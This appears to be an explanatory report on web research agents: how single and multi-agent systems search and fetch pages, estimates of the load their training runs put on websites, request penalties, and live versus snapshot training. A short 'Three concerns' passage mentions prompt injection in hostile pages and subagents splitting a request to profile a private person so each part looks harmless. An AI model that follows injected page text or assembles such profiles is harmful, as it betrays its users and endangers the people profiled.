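# Web research agents that make many live requests: managing load, page content and misuse

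## How web research agents work

A web research agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that answers questions by searching the web and reading what it finds. A plain chatbot answers from what it learned in training, while an agent calls tools in a loop, choosing each step based on the results of the last, until it has enough to write an answer. Many current products run several agents on one question at the same time, so a one-sentence question can lead to a hundred or more searches and page visits. Most of the websites they visit belong to people who never agreed to take part.

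Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 account of the Research feature in its chatbot Claude, includes a good example of a research task, which is to identify the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each look-up is easy because companies name their directors on their own sites and in their filings. But the sector has around seventy companies, so the task requires about seventy look-ups, with the results collected in one long table.

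### A single agent

The model cannot reach the internet by itself, so it writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives it an input, such as a search query for the list of companies in the sector. The software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the conversation. The model then reads the whole conversation again and writes either another tool call or the answer. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the current documentation for developers, describes this cycle and gives its usual length as one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for research that compares several things. Research covering seventy boards would take far more searches than that.

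Web research agents both search for pages and fetch them. A search goes to a search service, which answers from its own index, so the sites in the results usually receive no request at that moment. A fetch retrieves the text at one address and normally does send a request to the site. The tool described in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* opens only addresses that the user supplied or that earlier results contained, a restriction meant to stop the model from leaking private data in an address it made up. An agent using this tool therefore has to search first when the user names no page. Some systems also let the agent look for text within a page. The browser in *SearchOS-V1* (2026), a research system with several cooperating agents, offers search, open and find, where find jumps to the passages of a page that match a keyword.

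Everything the agent reads accumulates in its context window, the amount of text the model can take in at one time. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to the fetch tool's documentation, an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, a large page of technical documentation about 25,000, and a research paper in PDF form about 125,000. The window in Anthropic's 2025 system held 200,000 tokens. One average page for each of seventy companies would use 175,000 of them, before counting search results or the model's own notes, and two long PDFs would not fit. Company filings, the most dependable source of directors' names, tend to be long. Newer versions of both tools reduce the problem by letting the model write a small program that filters the results before they enter the window.

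In Anthropic's test the single agent failed on the board question. It searched slowly, one query after another, and never found the full answer.

### An orchestrator with subagents

Anthropic's Research system of 2025 divided the work among several agents. An orchestrator, called the lead agent, read the question, made a plan and saved it outside its own context, because the software would cut off anything past 200,000 tokens. It then started subagents, each with its own task, tools and empty context window. Each subagent searched, judged the results, refined its next query and returned its findings. The orchestrator reviewed the combined findings and either started more subagents or stopped. A separate agent matched the claims in the final text to their sources.

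If the orchestrator gives seven subagents ten companies each, every subagent reads about 25,000 tokens of average-length pages, which fits easily in its context window, and returns only the names. The orchestrator receives perhaps 700 names, or a few thousand tokens, and never sees the pages. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger who had been sceptical of multi-agent systems until he read Anthropic's account, thought the key benefit was that separate contexts let a system process much more text despite the limited size of each window.

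Working in parallel also cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. The orchestrator started three to five subagents at once, and each subagent used three or more tools at once, so a single user could have nine to fifteen tool calls, or more, running at the same time.

Early versions misjudged how much work a question needed. They started 50 subagents for simple queries and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and their agents distracted one another with updates. When a search finds nothing, an agent can't easily tell whether to stop or try other words. Vague instructions also wasted work. When subagents were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

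Anthropic's remedy was mostly better instructions. The orchestrator had to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The prompt also set out how much effort to spend:

| Kind of question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 subagents | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | more than 10 subagents | not specified |

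So a comparison could take 20 to 60 calls. These rules are only text that the model reads and usually follows. Developers can set a firmer limit in software by capping the number of uses of Anthropic's search and fetch tools, and any call beyond the cap returns an error. The fetch tool's documentation lists no default cap, so an operator who wants one has to set it.

The 2025 system also worked in batches. The orchestrator waited for every subagent in a set to finish before it went on, so one slow search could hold up everything. Later designs drop this wait. *SearchOS-V1* starts ready tasks as soon as places are free, taking those with the highest priority first. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel* (2026) describes a similar plan from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, with a router that hands out tasks and workers that report back whenever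 they finish. Continuous dispatch shortens the wait for users and removes the lulls that websites had between batches of requests. Parallel agents have also become a consumer product. On October 16, 2026, OpenAI began to let some subscribers send one request to several agents at once, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users*.

### What the extra agents buy

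On an internal Anthropic evaluation, a team of agents with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2%. Anthropic's post doesn't give the two scores behind this figure, so the gain could be a rise from about 20% to 38% correct or from about 50% to 95%. The team probably also used more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times the single agent's use.

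Anthropic's engineers wrote that such systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought that to 95%. The model still matters a good deal, since moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

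Outside evidence supports the same conclusion for broad searches. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on eight tasks. One task, filling in a large table from real web searches, is close to the board question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.05 as an orchestrator and 7.01 alone. The comparison isn't clean, because the orchestrator could hand work to subagents running on several different models. But the best of those models scored only 8.13 alone, and even the weakest orchestrator reached 11.32, so dividing the work evidently helped. Scores were still low overall, with the best orchestrator, GPT-5.4, at 38.67.

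Using more agents did not reliably produce faster or better results. Gao and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time, with a moderate number of subagents running at once. On the table-filling task, higher spending did not necessarily improve the score. The weakest step was usually the last, when the orchestrator combines what the subagents return. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) reports that findings relevant to another subagent have to travel through the orchestrator, and that critical details often disappear after several such handoffs. If one subagent finds that two of the seventy companies have merged, the subagent working on the other company will not receive this information unless the orchestrator detects the connection and passes it on.

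The board question suits this design because no company's answer depends on another's. The design would help much less with "which other boards does the newest director of the largest company sit on?", because the agents must identify the company, then the director, then the other boards. *PARSER* (2026), a system in which agents read parts of a long document in parallel, addresses this difficulty. When workers read their parts independently and only once, they cannot recognise the later links of a chain before the earlier ones have been found. Several rounds of delegation can solve this, but each round has to wait for the one before it.

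*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that using subagents gave only a small gain over a single agent on randomly drawn programming tasks, at several times the cost. On one hard task, the single agent passed 47% of the hidden tests and the version with subagents passed 77%. Yet a single agent could recover part of the multi-agent gain if it was given a one-sentence instruction to probe the reference program first, or if it passed its work to a fresh session. The fresh session addresses what the study calls context rot, in which an agent with a long history keeps making small edits that barely help. Some of the apparent benefit of subagents may therefore come from starting without that history.

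### Training by repetition

AI companies train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A program or another model scores the result. For the board question, it might check the names against a known list. The training software then adjusts the model to make the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely, and repeats the process with other tasks.

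Training affects websites mainly by multiplying requests. A user asks for the seventy boards once, but a training run that attempts the question sixteen times does the searching and reading up to sixteen times, and the run includes many other questions.

The training score also affects how many pages an agent opens. If the score counts only correct names, a rollout that opened 400 pages scores the same as one that found as many names in 80, so training doesn't favor the one that opened fewer. When Anthropic evaluated its Research system, it graded, among other things, whether the agent had used the right tools a reasonable number of times. A training score could include the same criterion.

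Some developers train only the orchestrator and leave the subagents unchanged. *PARSER* is part of a growing line of work that does this, and it attributes the same approach to commercial agent swarms such as that of Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi. This simplifies training but would not by itself reduce the load on websites, because the subagents still have to search in every rollout.

### What arrives at the website

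To fetch a page, the agent's software sends the site's server a request containing a method (GET, for reading a page), an address and some header lines, one of which can name the software. The server tries to find or build the page, then returns a status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a missing page, along with any content. Building a page can require a series of database queries, which uses far more of the server's resources than reading a stored file.

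The server does not need to know why anyone wants the page. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke), the standard that defines these messages, describes this as a deliberate feature because it lets many kinds of programs use the same web. It also notes that a program can send a request with no human present. Seventy requests from a research agent can therefore look much like seventy requests from readers, unless the agent identifies itself or its pace reveals it.

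The number of requests per tool call varies. Opening a page in a full browser can cause dozens of requests, for images, scripts and fonts as well as text. A tool that fetches only the text, such as Anthropic's fetch tool, makes far fewer. If a cache already holds the page, a fetch may cause no request to the site.

*HTTP Caching* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines a cache as a store of earlier responses together with the software that manages them. Each stored response has a lifetime. While the response is fresh, the cache can return it without contacting the origin server, which holds the authoritative version. Once it is stale, the cache can ask the origin server whether it is still valid. A shared cache serves many users, and when several of them request the same missing page at once, it can merge their requests into one. In the semiconductor example, where two subagents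 duplicated work, a shared cache could have let sites answer only once for each page that both subagents opened. The drawback is that a copy can be out of date, which matters for a list of directors if one of them resigned last week.

Large websites run their own caches, but agents may benefit from them less than readers do. In The Signpost (2025), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteer community, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, explained that the data centre nearest the reader keeps copies of articles that people request repeatedly. An article that nobody has opened for a while has to come from the core data centre. According to the slides *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, human requests frequently end at the cache, while bot requests are more likely to go past it because crawlers also visit unpopular pages. Research agents are more selective than crawlers, but people send them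 after facts that are hard to find, which tend to be on pages that few others have opened lately. An agent therefore probably puts more load on a site per page than an ordinary reader does.

### Three concerns

Load on websites is the most immediate concern. The agents' operator pays for the tokens, but the site's owner pays for the bandwidth and computing, so wasteful searching also costs someone who gets nothing from it. The owner can publish a robots.txt file listing the pages that automated visitors should leave alone, but the file can't slow down a visitor that ignores it.

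Pages also affect the agents that read them, because their text enters the same context window as the user's instructions. The text may be of poor quality. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms, sites built to rank high in search results, over academic PDFs and personal blogs. A hostile page may contain a prompt injection, text that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. In either case, a subagent can pass the problem on to an orchestrator that never saw the page, in a summary that looks sound.

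The loop that collects the names of seventy companies' directors can also collect one private person's employer, address and habits. Researching and verifying information about people, places or organizations accounted for about 5% of the use of Anthropic's Research feature in 2025, and most of that was presumably ordinary. Misuse is harder to spot when an orchestrator delegates work to subagents, because each subagent may receive a part of the request that looks harmless, and only the orchestrator has all of it.

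## Estimating how many requests a task or training run will make

Developers of web research agents usually track tokens, tool calls and running time. None of these equals the number of requests that websites receive, but an operator can estimate that number by multiplying a few factors. For a training run the formula is

requests = S × T × R × C × Q × A × (1 − H)

| Symbol | Factor | What to count |
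|---|---|---|
| S | Training steps | Rounds in which the software collects rollouts and then adjusts the model |
| T | Tasks per step | Every task attempted in a round, including any whose rollouts the software later throws away |
| R | Rollouts per task | Separate attempts at the same task |
| C | Tool calls per rollout | The average, with failed rollouts included |
| Q | Requests per tool call | The average over all tools: zero for a call that reaches no website, dozens for a page opened in a full browser |
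| A | Attempts per request | The effect of retries: 1 if the software never retries, 1.1 if it sends one request in ten a second time |
| H | Cache hit rate | The share of requests that a stored copy answers |

Since searches normally reach only the search service, it helps to run the formula twice, once for searches and once for page fetches.

A single user task has no training steps and no repeated rollouts, which leaves a shorter version:

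requests = agents × tool calls per agent × Q × A × (1 − H)

In the question about the boards of seventy companies, seven subagents each handle ten. If every company needs one search and one fetch, the subagents make 140 tool calls, 70 of them to company websites. Those 70 fetches send about 70 requests if the tool fetches only text, but 3,500 if it is a full browser that makes 50 requests per page. A log of tool calls would show 140 calls either way. Many tasks are smaller than this one (the planning assumption for OffSeeker, another research agent, is 15 search calls per task), but training repeats them thousands of times.

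### A worked example: OpenWebRL

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) describes a training run on real websites and gives many of the values needed for the formula. The model is small, with 4 billion parameters, and operates a browser much as a person does, by looking at a screenshot and then clicking, typing or scrolling. It works without subagents on a pool of about 2,200 training tasks.

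The main run had 90 training steps, each using 48 tasks with 5 rollouts per task. That makes 21,600 rollouts, but the team collected about 54,000, mainly because of the training method, which compares each rollout with the other four for the same task. When all five succeed or all five fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so the software discards the group and keeps collecting until it has 48 useful ones. If all 54,000 rollouts belong to those 90 steps, each step attempted about 120 tasks and used 40% of them. The discarded rollouts also sent requests to websites, so an estimate from the configuration file alone would have been too low by a factor of 2.5.

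The number of judge calls is also a poor substitute for the number of rollouts. Yang and colleagues put a typical run at 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1, the model that decides whether a rollout succeeded. These calls go to OpenAI and put no load on the websites in the tasks. The software also skips the judge when a rollout ends without an answer, for example because it ran out of turns or the browser failed. Such a rollout may have opened as many pages as any other. (The figure works out at exactly 480 calls per training step, so it is probably a calculation and not a count.)

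A rollout consists of turns, the rounds of the agent's loop. The cap was 15 turns for the first 90 training steps and 30 turns for a second stage of 50 steps. The average fell from 14.0 turns at the start to 8.9 after 80 steps. These averages probably come from test runs with a cap of 30, because an average of 14.0 under a cap of 15 would mean that nearly every rollout ran out of turns. If training rollouts averaged the same, 54,000 of them would contain between 480,000 and 760,000 turns.

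Each turn contains at least one browser action and may contain several, such as clicking a search box, typing a query and pressing Enter. Most of the 13 available actions, including scrolling and hovering, do not normally open a new page. The published settings don't include the share that do, or the number of requests per page. The table fills these gaps with guesses:

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
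|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 54,000 | 54,000 | 54,000 | Reported |
| Turns per rollout | 8.9 | 11.5 | 14.0 | Reported, but assumed to apply to training |
| Browser actions per turn | 1 | 1 | 1 | Assumed; the true figure is higher |
| **Browser actions** | **480,000** | **620,000** | **760,000** | Derived |
| Share of actions that open a page | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Assumed |
| **Pages opened** | **120,000** | **210,000** | **380,000** | Derived |
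| Requests per page | 20 | 50 | 100 | Assumed |
| Attempts per request | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Assumed |
| Cache hit rate | 20% | 10% | 0% | Assumed |
| **Requests** | **2 million** | **10 million** | **45 million** | Derived |

The design partly supports two of the assumptions. The software retried a failed browser step up to twice and retried opening the first page several times, so the number of attempts must be somewhat above 1. Each rollout ran in its own isolated browser, which suggests that rollouts did not share stored copies of pages. A browser can still reuse a logo or a script while it stays on one site, so the assumed cache hit rates are modest rather than zero.

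The high estimate is more than twenty times the low one. Uncertainty about the number of requests per page contributes most to this gap. That number is also the easiest factor to measure, because an operator can open a few hundred pages from the task list and read the count from the browser's network log. Uncertainty about the length of rollouts changes the result by a factor of only 1.6.

The total estimate could also be too low. If the 54,000 rollouts cover only the first stage, the 50 later training steps under the higher cap would have added about 30,000 more, assuming the same number of rollouts per step.

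The load on websites also depends on how fast the requests arrive. Yang and colleagues ran 80 to 100 browsers at once and stopped any rollout after 600 seconds. If 100 browsers were always busy, 54,000 rollouts would take at most 90 hours, and the middle estimate would mean an average of at least 32 requests per second across all sites. Most rollouts presumably ended well before the time limit, so the real rate was probably higher. The rate was also uneven, because all five rollouts of a task start from the same address and one site can receive several of them close together.

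A larger omission is the work around the main run. To teach the model the basics before reinforcement learning, the team had a much bigger model attempt 15,601 tasks four times each. That produced about 62,400 rollouts, more than the main run, and the team kept 412 of them as demonstrations. The paper also compares more than a dozen training variants, with different caps, judges and starting points. Most of these needed their own run, though some were probably shorter than the main one. A research project can easily send several times as many requests as its main run, so whoever approves the project should ask for an estimate of the total.

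Some of the requests helped neither the agent nor the websites. In a sample of 100 failed attempts by the trained agent, 51 failed because of problems with access or the browsing environment. The software could blocklist sites that were repeatedly unreachable or hostile, which saves requests in later training.

### Training for speed

The formula treats the number of tool calls per rollout as constant, but training changes it. In OpenWebRL, the average fell by more than a third, even though the reward included no penalty for extra turns. A rollout that reached the cap without an answer received no reward, which favored finishing sooner. An estimate based on the untrained model's average would have been too high for traffic later in the run.

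Training an orchestrator can have the opposite effect. The most detailed public account is *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the model's Agent Swarm feature, the orchestrator learns when to start subagents and how many to start.

The team trained only the orchestrator, because a wrong final answer doesn't show which of many agents made the mistake and because training all the agents at once is unstable. The subagents were frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the training software treated their output as outside information, like the text of a web page. Freezing the subagents affects websites because a subagent that tends to repeat queries will do so throughout the run. The orchestrator can reduce the repetition only by starting fewer subagents or giving them better tasks.

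The reward for a rollout had three terms:

reward = λ₁ × parallelism + λ₂ × finished subtasks + performance

Performance measures the quality of the final result. The parallelism term rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, because early in training it tends to do everything itself, a failure the team calls serial collapse. With this term alone, the orchestrator could earn reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the term for finished subtasks rewards work that subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero over training, so only performance counts by the end.

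The team also limited the length of a rollout, using a measure called critical steps. A rollout goes through stages, and in each one the orchestrator either uses a tool or starts a group of subagents. The measure adds up the orchestrator's own steps and, for each group, the steps of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the longest-running subagent)

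On the board question, one agent making 140 tool calls in sequence uses 140 critical steps. Seven subagents making 20 calls each use 21, one to start them and 20 for the slowest. If the orchestrator gives every company to two subagents as a cross-check, the traffic doubles to 280 calls, but the number of critical steps is still 21. Critical steps measure waiting time well, but not the amount of traffic. The finished-subtasks term doesn't penalize the duplication either, because a subagent that repeats another's work still finishes its subtask. The model's wider training included a reward for using fewer tokens, which may discourage some duplication.

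The training tasks also encouraged parallel work. Many required wide searches or large batches of downloads that a single agent could hardly complete within its limits, and *Kimi K2.5* shows parallelism rising gradually during training. An estimate from the first few training steps would therefore probably be too low, the opposite of the error in OpenWebRL. The software can manage up to 100,000 agent tasks at once during reinforcement learning, but that figure is a capacity and includes tasks, such as programming, that may never use the web. At that capacity, if only one in a hundred tasks opened a page in a given second, websites would receive 1,000 page visits that second.

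Moonshot AI's Agent Swarm launched in January 2026 with a limit of 100 subagents and 1,500 steps per task. In April the limits rose to 300 subagents and about 4,000 steps, according to the company's guide, *Agent Swarm*. The average per subagent fell slightly, from 15 steps to about 13, so the growth came from adding agents. If half of the 4,000 steps fetch a page, one user's task sends websites 2,000 requests with a text-only tool, or 100,000 with a browser that makes 50 requests per page.

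These requests may go to only a few sites. One example in the guide uses 300 subagents to find the leading creators in 100 categories on YouTube. Another collects more than 200 articles by the essayist Paul Graham, most of which are on his personal website. The first task would have no noticeable effect on YouTube's load, but a task like the second could noticeably increase the load on a small site.

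On WideSearch, a test that requires filling in large tables from the web, the item-level F1 score rose from 72.8% with a single agent to 79.0% with the swarm. (F1 combines the share of an agent's entries that are correct with the share of the required entries it found.) The swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. On BrowseComp, the test of obscure facts, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 78.4%, but a single agent that cleared its history whenever its context window filled up reached 74.9%, so most of that improvement did not require a swarm.

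*Kimi K2.5* gives no total for tool calls, so its speed figures don't show whether the swarm sent more or fewer requests than the single agent. If the swarm sent the same number and finished 4.5 times faster, websites received requests at 4.5 times the rate.

### Fewer turns, more calls

A smaller experiment allows an estimate of the missing total. In *W&D*, Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026) used a single agent and did no training. Before every turn, the software instructed the agent to make at least a certain number of tool calls and at most one more. The table shows their results for GPT-5 on 100 BrowseComp questions with a cap of 100 turns. The estimated number of tool calls is the number of turns multiplied by the number of calls requested per turn.

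| Calls requested per turn | Average turns | Estimated tool calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.7 | 46 | 66% |
| 2 | 27.1 | 54 | 68% |
| 3 | 23.8 | 71 | 68% |
| 5 | 19.9 | 100 | 60% |
| 8 | 15.2 | 122 | 63% |

Asking for more calls per turn cut the number of turns by up to two thirds and multiplied the number of calls by up to 2.7, but accuracy hardly improved. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points could be chance. The safest reading is that three calls per turn did about as well as one, and that eight added a lot of traffic with no visible gain in accuracy.

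Lin and colleagues emphasise time and money, and the savings in both are clear. With three calls per turn, the agent took 904 seconds per question instead of 1,523, and the cost of 100 questions fell from $102.50 to $65.70. That cost includes tool fees, but it fell even though the number of calls did not, presumably because the model had to reason less often. The number of requests can't be estimated from either the time or the cost. Two of the three-call runs scored 68%, one with about 71 calls per question and the other, capped at 25 turns, with about 48. The reported time and cost could be from either run. Either way, outside services received a call every 13 to 19 seconds, compared with one every 33 seconds when the agent made single calls.

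Other models made more tool calls for a smaller gain in accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, took 78 turns with one call per turn and 52.5 turns with three. Its tool calls roughly doubled, from 78 to about 158, while its accuracy rose from 38% to 39%.

The best score in the study, 74%, came from a schedule of three calls per turn at first, two after turn 25 and one after turn 50. This schedule saves requests only in runs longer than 25 turns. The average run ended after 23.5 turns, so a typical question still involved three calls per turn throughout.

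Some of the extra calls helped catch errors. In one case, a tool failed to extract the text of a PDF about university tuition, and the tool's summarising model invented an answer. The agent making single calls accepted it, but the agent making parallel calls had requested the same information several times and received conflicting answers, so it kept searching until it found the right figure. A cache can also serve repeated reads like these without new live requests.

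### Less repetition through training

Training can also teach an agent to stop repeating searches. In *ModalSearcher*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to search the live web for text and images. Before reinforcement learning, when the model couldn't find a clue, it tended to repeat the same or nearly the same query until it reached the maximum number of turns.

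The scale was similar to that of OpenWebRL. Each training step used 96 tasks with 6 rollouts each, or 576 rollouts, and the software could run up to 768 at once. The 110 training steps in the published charts therefore represent about 63,000 rollouts. The settings specify four full passes over the training tasks, which would require about 141,000. The software cached search results and reused them when another rollout of the same task issued the same query, with a hit rate of 18% to 22%. This is one of the few measured values for H, and it means that about a fifth of the calls the cache covered did not reach outside services.

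Yin and colleagues counted two searches as a repeat if the queries were nearly identical in meaning (a similarity above 0.9 out of 1) and at least three of the five results were the same. Over the 110 training steps, the average number of repeats per rollout fell, with some fluctuation. The share of rollouts that hit the turn limit also fell, after an early peak of nearly 20%. The reward gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for correctly formatted tool calls, with no penalty for searching. As in OpenWebRL, the turn limit probably reduced the repeats, since a rollout that uses all its turns on repeated searches has none left for finding the answer.

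The decline in repeats overstates the decline in searches, because the measure counts pairs of near-identical searches. For example, cutting five such searches to three is a 40% drop, but it cuts the number of pairs from ten to three, a 70% drop.

Training made the agent a better searcher, but it did not consistently reduce the total number of searches, since searching well on some tasks means looking in more places. The trained model made fewer searches than the original on two benchmarks and more on two others. This comparison leaves out the pages that the agent opened, which matter more to most websites. On one set of 200 questions, repeats fell from 71% to 52% of image searches, but the share of questions on which the model used image search rose from 38% to 93%. If the model made as many image searches as before on each question where it used them, the number of repeats rose by about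 80%.

### Charging for requests

A developer who wants fewer requests can make them part of what training optimises. Ma, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk*, published in October, propose a way to do so. Their agent has budgets for three costs: the number of requests, the delay, and a penalty for failed operations such as a rejected form or a blocked visit. Training maximises

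expected reward − sum over the three costs of λ × (expected cost − budget)

Each λ is the weight of the penalty on one budgeted quantity. It rises while that quantity's average is above budget, which discourages behaviour that uses a lot of it, and falls while the average is below. The average can stay within budget even when a few rollouts are disastrous, so the design also penalises the average loss among the worst rollouts, for instance the worst 10%. This measure, called conditional value at risk (CVaR), comes from finance.

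| Training setup | Requests per task | Tasks completed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 10–12 | 72.3% | 18.2% |
| Budget only | 8–10 | 74.8% | 16.1% |
| Budget and failure risk | 7–9 | 77.1% | 14.4% |
| With the CVaR penalty | 6–8 | 80.5% | 12.5% |

Based on the midpoint of each range, requests per completed task fell from about 15 to about 9. This is the most direct evidence among the studies here because it counts requests rather than turns, searches or seconds. It also suggests that an agent can make fewer requests without losing accuracy. An agent that avoids blocked pages and failed forms wastes fewer requests and completes more tasks.

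The experiment is weak. Ma and colleagues tested on 30 to 70 "site templates" and do not establish that these behave like live websites. Their agent is a conventional network that chooses among 30 to 200 possible actions, not a language model that writes its own queries. The request budget is 12 in the description of the method and 35 in the description of the experiment, but the agent made only 10 to 12 requests without any constraint. The penalty on requests rises only when the agent exceeds its budget, so it should have stayed close to zero, and it is hard to see how the budget alone could have reduced requests to 8 to 10. One published formula also adds the cost terms where another subtracts them. Penalizing requests is a sound idea with a long history in reinforcement learning, but the size of these savings is not a reliable basis for planning.

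The Kimi Team found that models trained under a rigid token limit often learned to cut their reasoning short and could not make good use of a higher limit later. *Kimi K2.5* addresses this by alternating between two training phases. In one, the model may use as many tokens as the maximum allows. In the other, a correct answer is rewarded only if it stays within a budget, which is based on the length of earlier correct answers to the same problem. The budget applies only to problems that the model already solves often enough. On an earlier Kimi model, this method reduced output by 25% to 30% with little effect on scores.

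A developer could set a budget for page requests in the same way, using the number that successful rollouts needed. For the board question, the developer would let the agent search widely until it could find most of the directors, and only then penalise it for opening 400 pages when 80 would do. The Kimi experiment covered only tokens, so the saving in requests would have to be measured separately.

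## Choosing between the live web and a copy for training

A budget for page requests reduces the load each rollout puts on websites. A developer can remove nearly all of that load by sending the agent's requests somewhere other than the live web during training. Researchers disagree about how well an agent trained this way handles real pages, and the published comparisons are less conclusive than their titles suggest.

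### Four training environments

In live training, every search and fetch goes to a real service. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran searches through Serper, which sells access to Google results, and fetched pages through a page-reading service.

A fixed snapshot replaces these services with a stored collection of pages. A program called a retriever ranks passages by how closely their meaning matches the query and returns the best ones. Many research teams use a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. ClueWeb22, a collection of 10 billion web documents, covers far more. *SearchGym* (2026) generates a network of linked facts and a matching set of documents instead of copying real pages, so every question has an answer that the agent can find.

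A recreated website is a working replica with its own code and database, running on the developer's machines. The agent can log in, fill in forms and change records, and the developer can reset everything afterwards.

A simulated search engine is a language model that reads a query and writes plausible results. *ZeroSearch* (2025) uses a separate model for this. In *SSRL* (2025), the agent writes its own search results from information stored in its weights.

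| Environment | Realism | Cost | Repeatability | Load on outside sites | Risk of side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live web | Full | About $1 per 1,000 searches, plus page reading | Poor, because pages and rankings change | Every request that no cache answers | Real, especially if the agent can submit forms |
| Snapshot | Real text, but old and incomplete | Storage and a retriever | High | None after collection | None |
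| Recreated websites | Working pages, often with invented data | About $3 to $4 per site, plus servers | High if resets work | Small, while copying | None if cut off from the internet |
| Simulated search | Plausible text that may be false | Computing time for the simulator | Moderate, because the output varies | None | None |

### The case for training live

In a study that first appeared in October 2025, Wan and colleagues tested eight 7-billion-parameter agents on 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers overall and on two of the hardest benchmarks, GAIA (realistic research tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions).

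| Agent | Trained on | All ten | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroSearch | Simulated search | 18.8 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| R1-Searcher | Wikipedia copy | 40.8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Search-R1 | Wikipedia copy | 50.9 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepResearcher | Live web | 56.6 | 20.6 | 10.2 |
| ASearcher | Live web | 57.6 | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Wan and colleagues, base agent | Live web | 61.4 | 26.2 | 9.6 |
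| WebSailor | Live web | 66.8 | 34.0 | 12.8 |
| Wan and colleagues, best agent | Live web | 71.1 | 49.2 | 17.6 |

Every live-trained agent has a higher average than every other agent. Wan and colleagues conclude that live search during training substantially improves performance, but the cause of the difference isn't clear.

Only 5.7 points separate Search-R1 from DeepResearcher, the weakest of the live-trained agents. The two agents came from different teams, and differences in how they were trained and tested could easily account for that gap. Wan and colleagues raised their own agent's score by 9.7 points while it used the live web throughout. They replaced a word-matching score with a language model grader, changed the training algorithm, selected better questions and let the agent recover from errors during the test.

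The agents differed in other ways too. DeepResearcher trained for 34 steps and the base agent for 320. WebSailor learned from carefully constructed questions. Some agents started from a raw language model and others from one already trained to follow instructions. The Search-R1 paper tested its agent only on stored pages, so the agent probably faced unfamiliar search results here. Even so, it narrowly beat ASearcher on GAIA, and both DeepResearcher and the base agent on Humanity's Last Exam.

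ZeroSearch's result looks like the effect of a technical fault. It scored 13.8% on HotpotQA and 53.9% on Bamboogle, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. No other agent's scores on these two sets differed by more than about 10 points. A mismatch between the agent and the test software could cause this gap, though Wan and colleagues don't investigate it.

A better test changes only the search service. *ProMMSearchAgent* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. One version trained with live text search and the other with a 2025 copy of Wikipedia. The live-trained version was 1.88 percentage points more accurate, but the Wikipedia-trained version reached over 96% of that performance and trained 13.1 times faster.

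The reward in this experiment probably helped training on the copy. Before training, the model tried each question eight times without tools. If every attempt failed, the software labelled the question as needing a search, and the agent later earned part of its reward just for searching on it. The agent could therefore learn when to search even if Wikipedia lacked the answer. The experiment suggests that live training can have a real advantage, but a much smaller one than the first table implies. It doesn't establish a general figure, because it is only one experiment and its image search used stored results.

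### When the copy lacks the answer

Snapshots seem worse than the live web partly because some of them are incomplete. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared three standard question sets with the 2018 copy of Wikipedia and found that 295,331 supporting documents were missing from the copy. Of the 9,000 questions they drew for training, 3,321 lacked complete evidence in it.

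Such questions can mislead an agent during training, although it learns nothing from those it always fails. Under one training method, the model answered 1,697 of the 3,321 correctly at least once, presumably from memory or by guessing. It got 831 of these right on every attempt, so there was no difference between attempts to learn from. It got the other 866 right only some of the time, and training reinforced whatever searches happened to come before a lucky guess. Nearly 10% of the training set was misleading in this way.

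Adding the missing documents raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences among the four training algorithms that Zhao and colleagues compared. When they removed the unanswerable questions instead, the original and repaired copies gave almost the same results. A developer can therefore avoid much of the problem by checking, before training, that the copy contains the evidence for every question.

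### Learning from recorded runs

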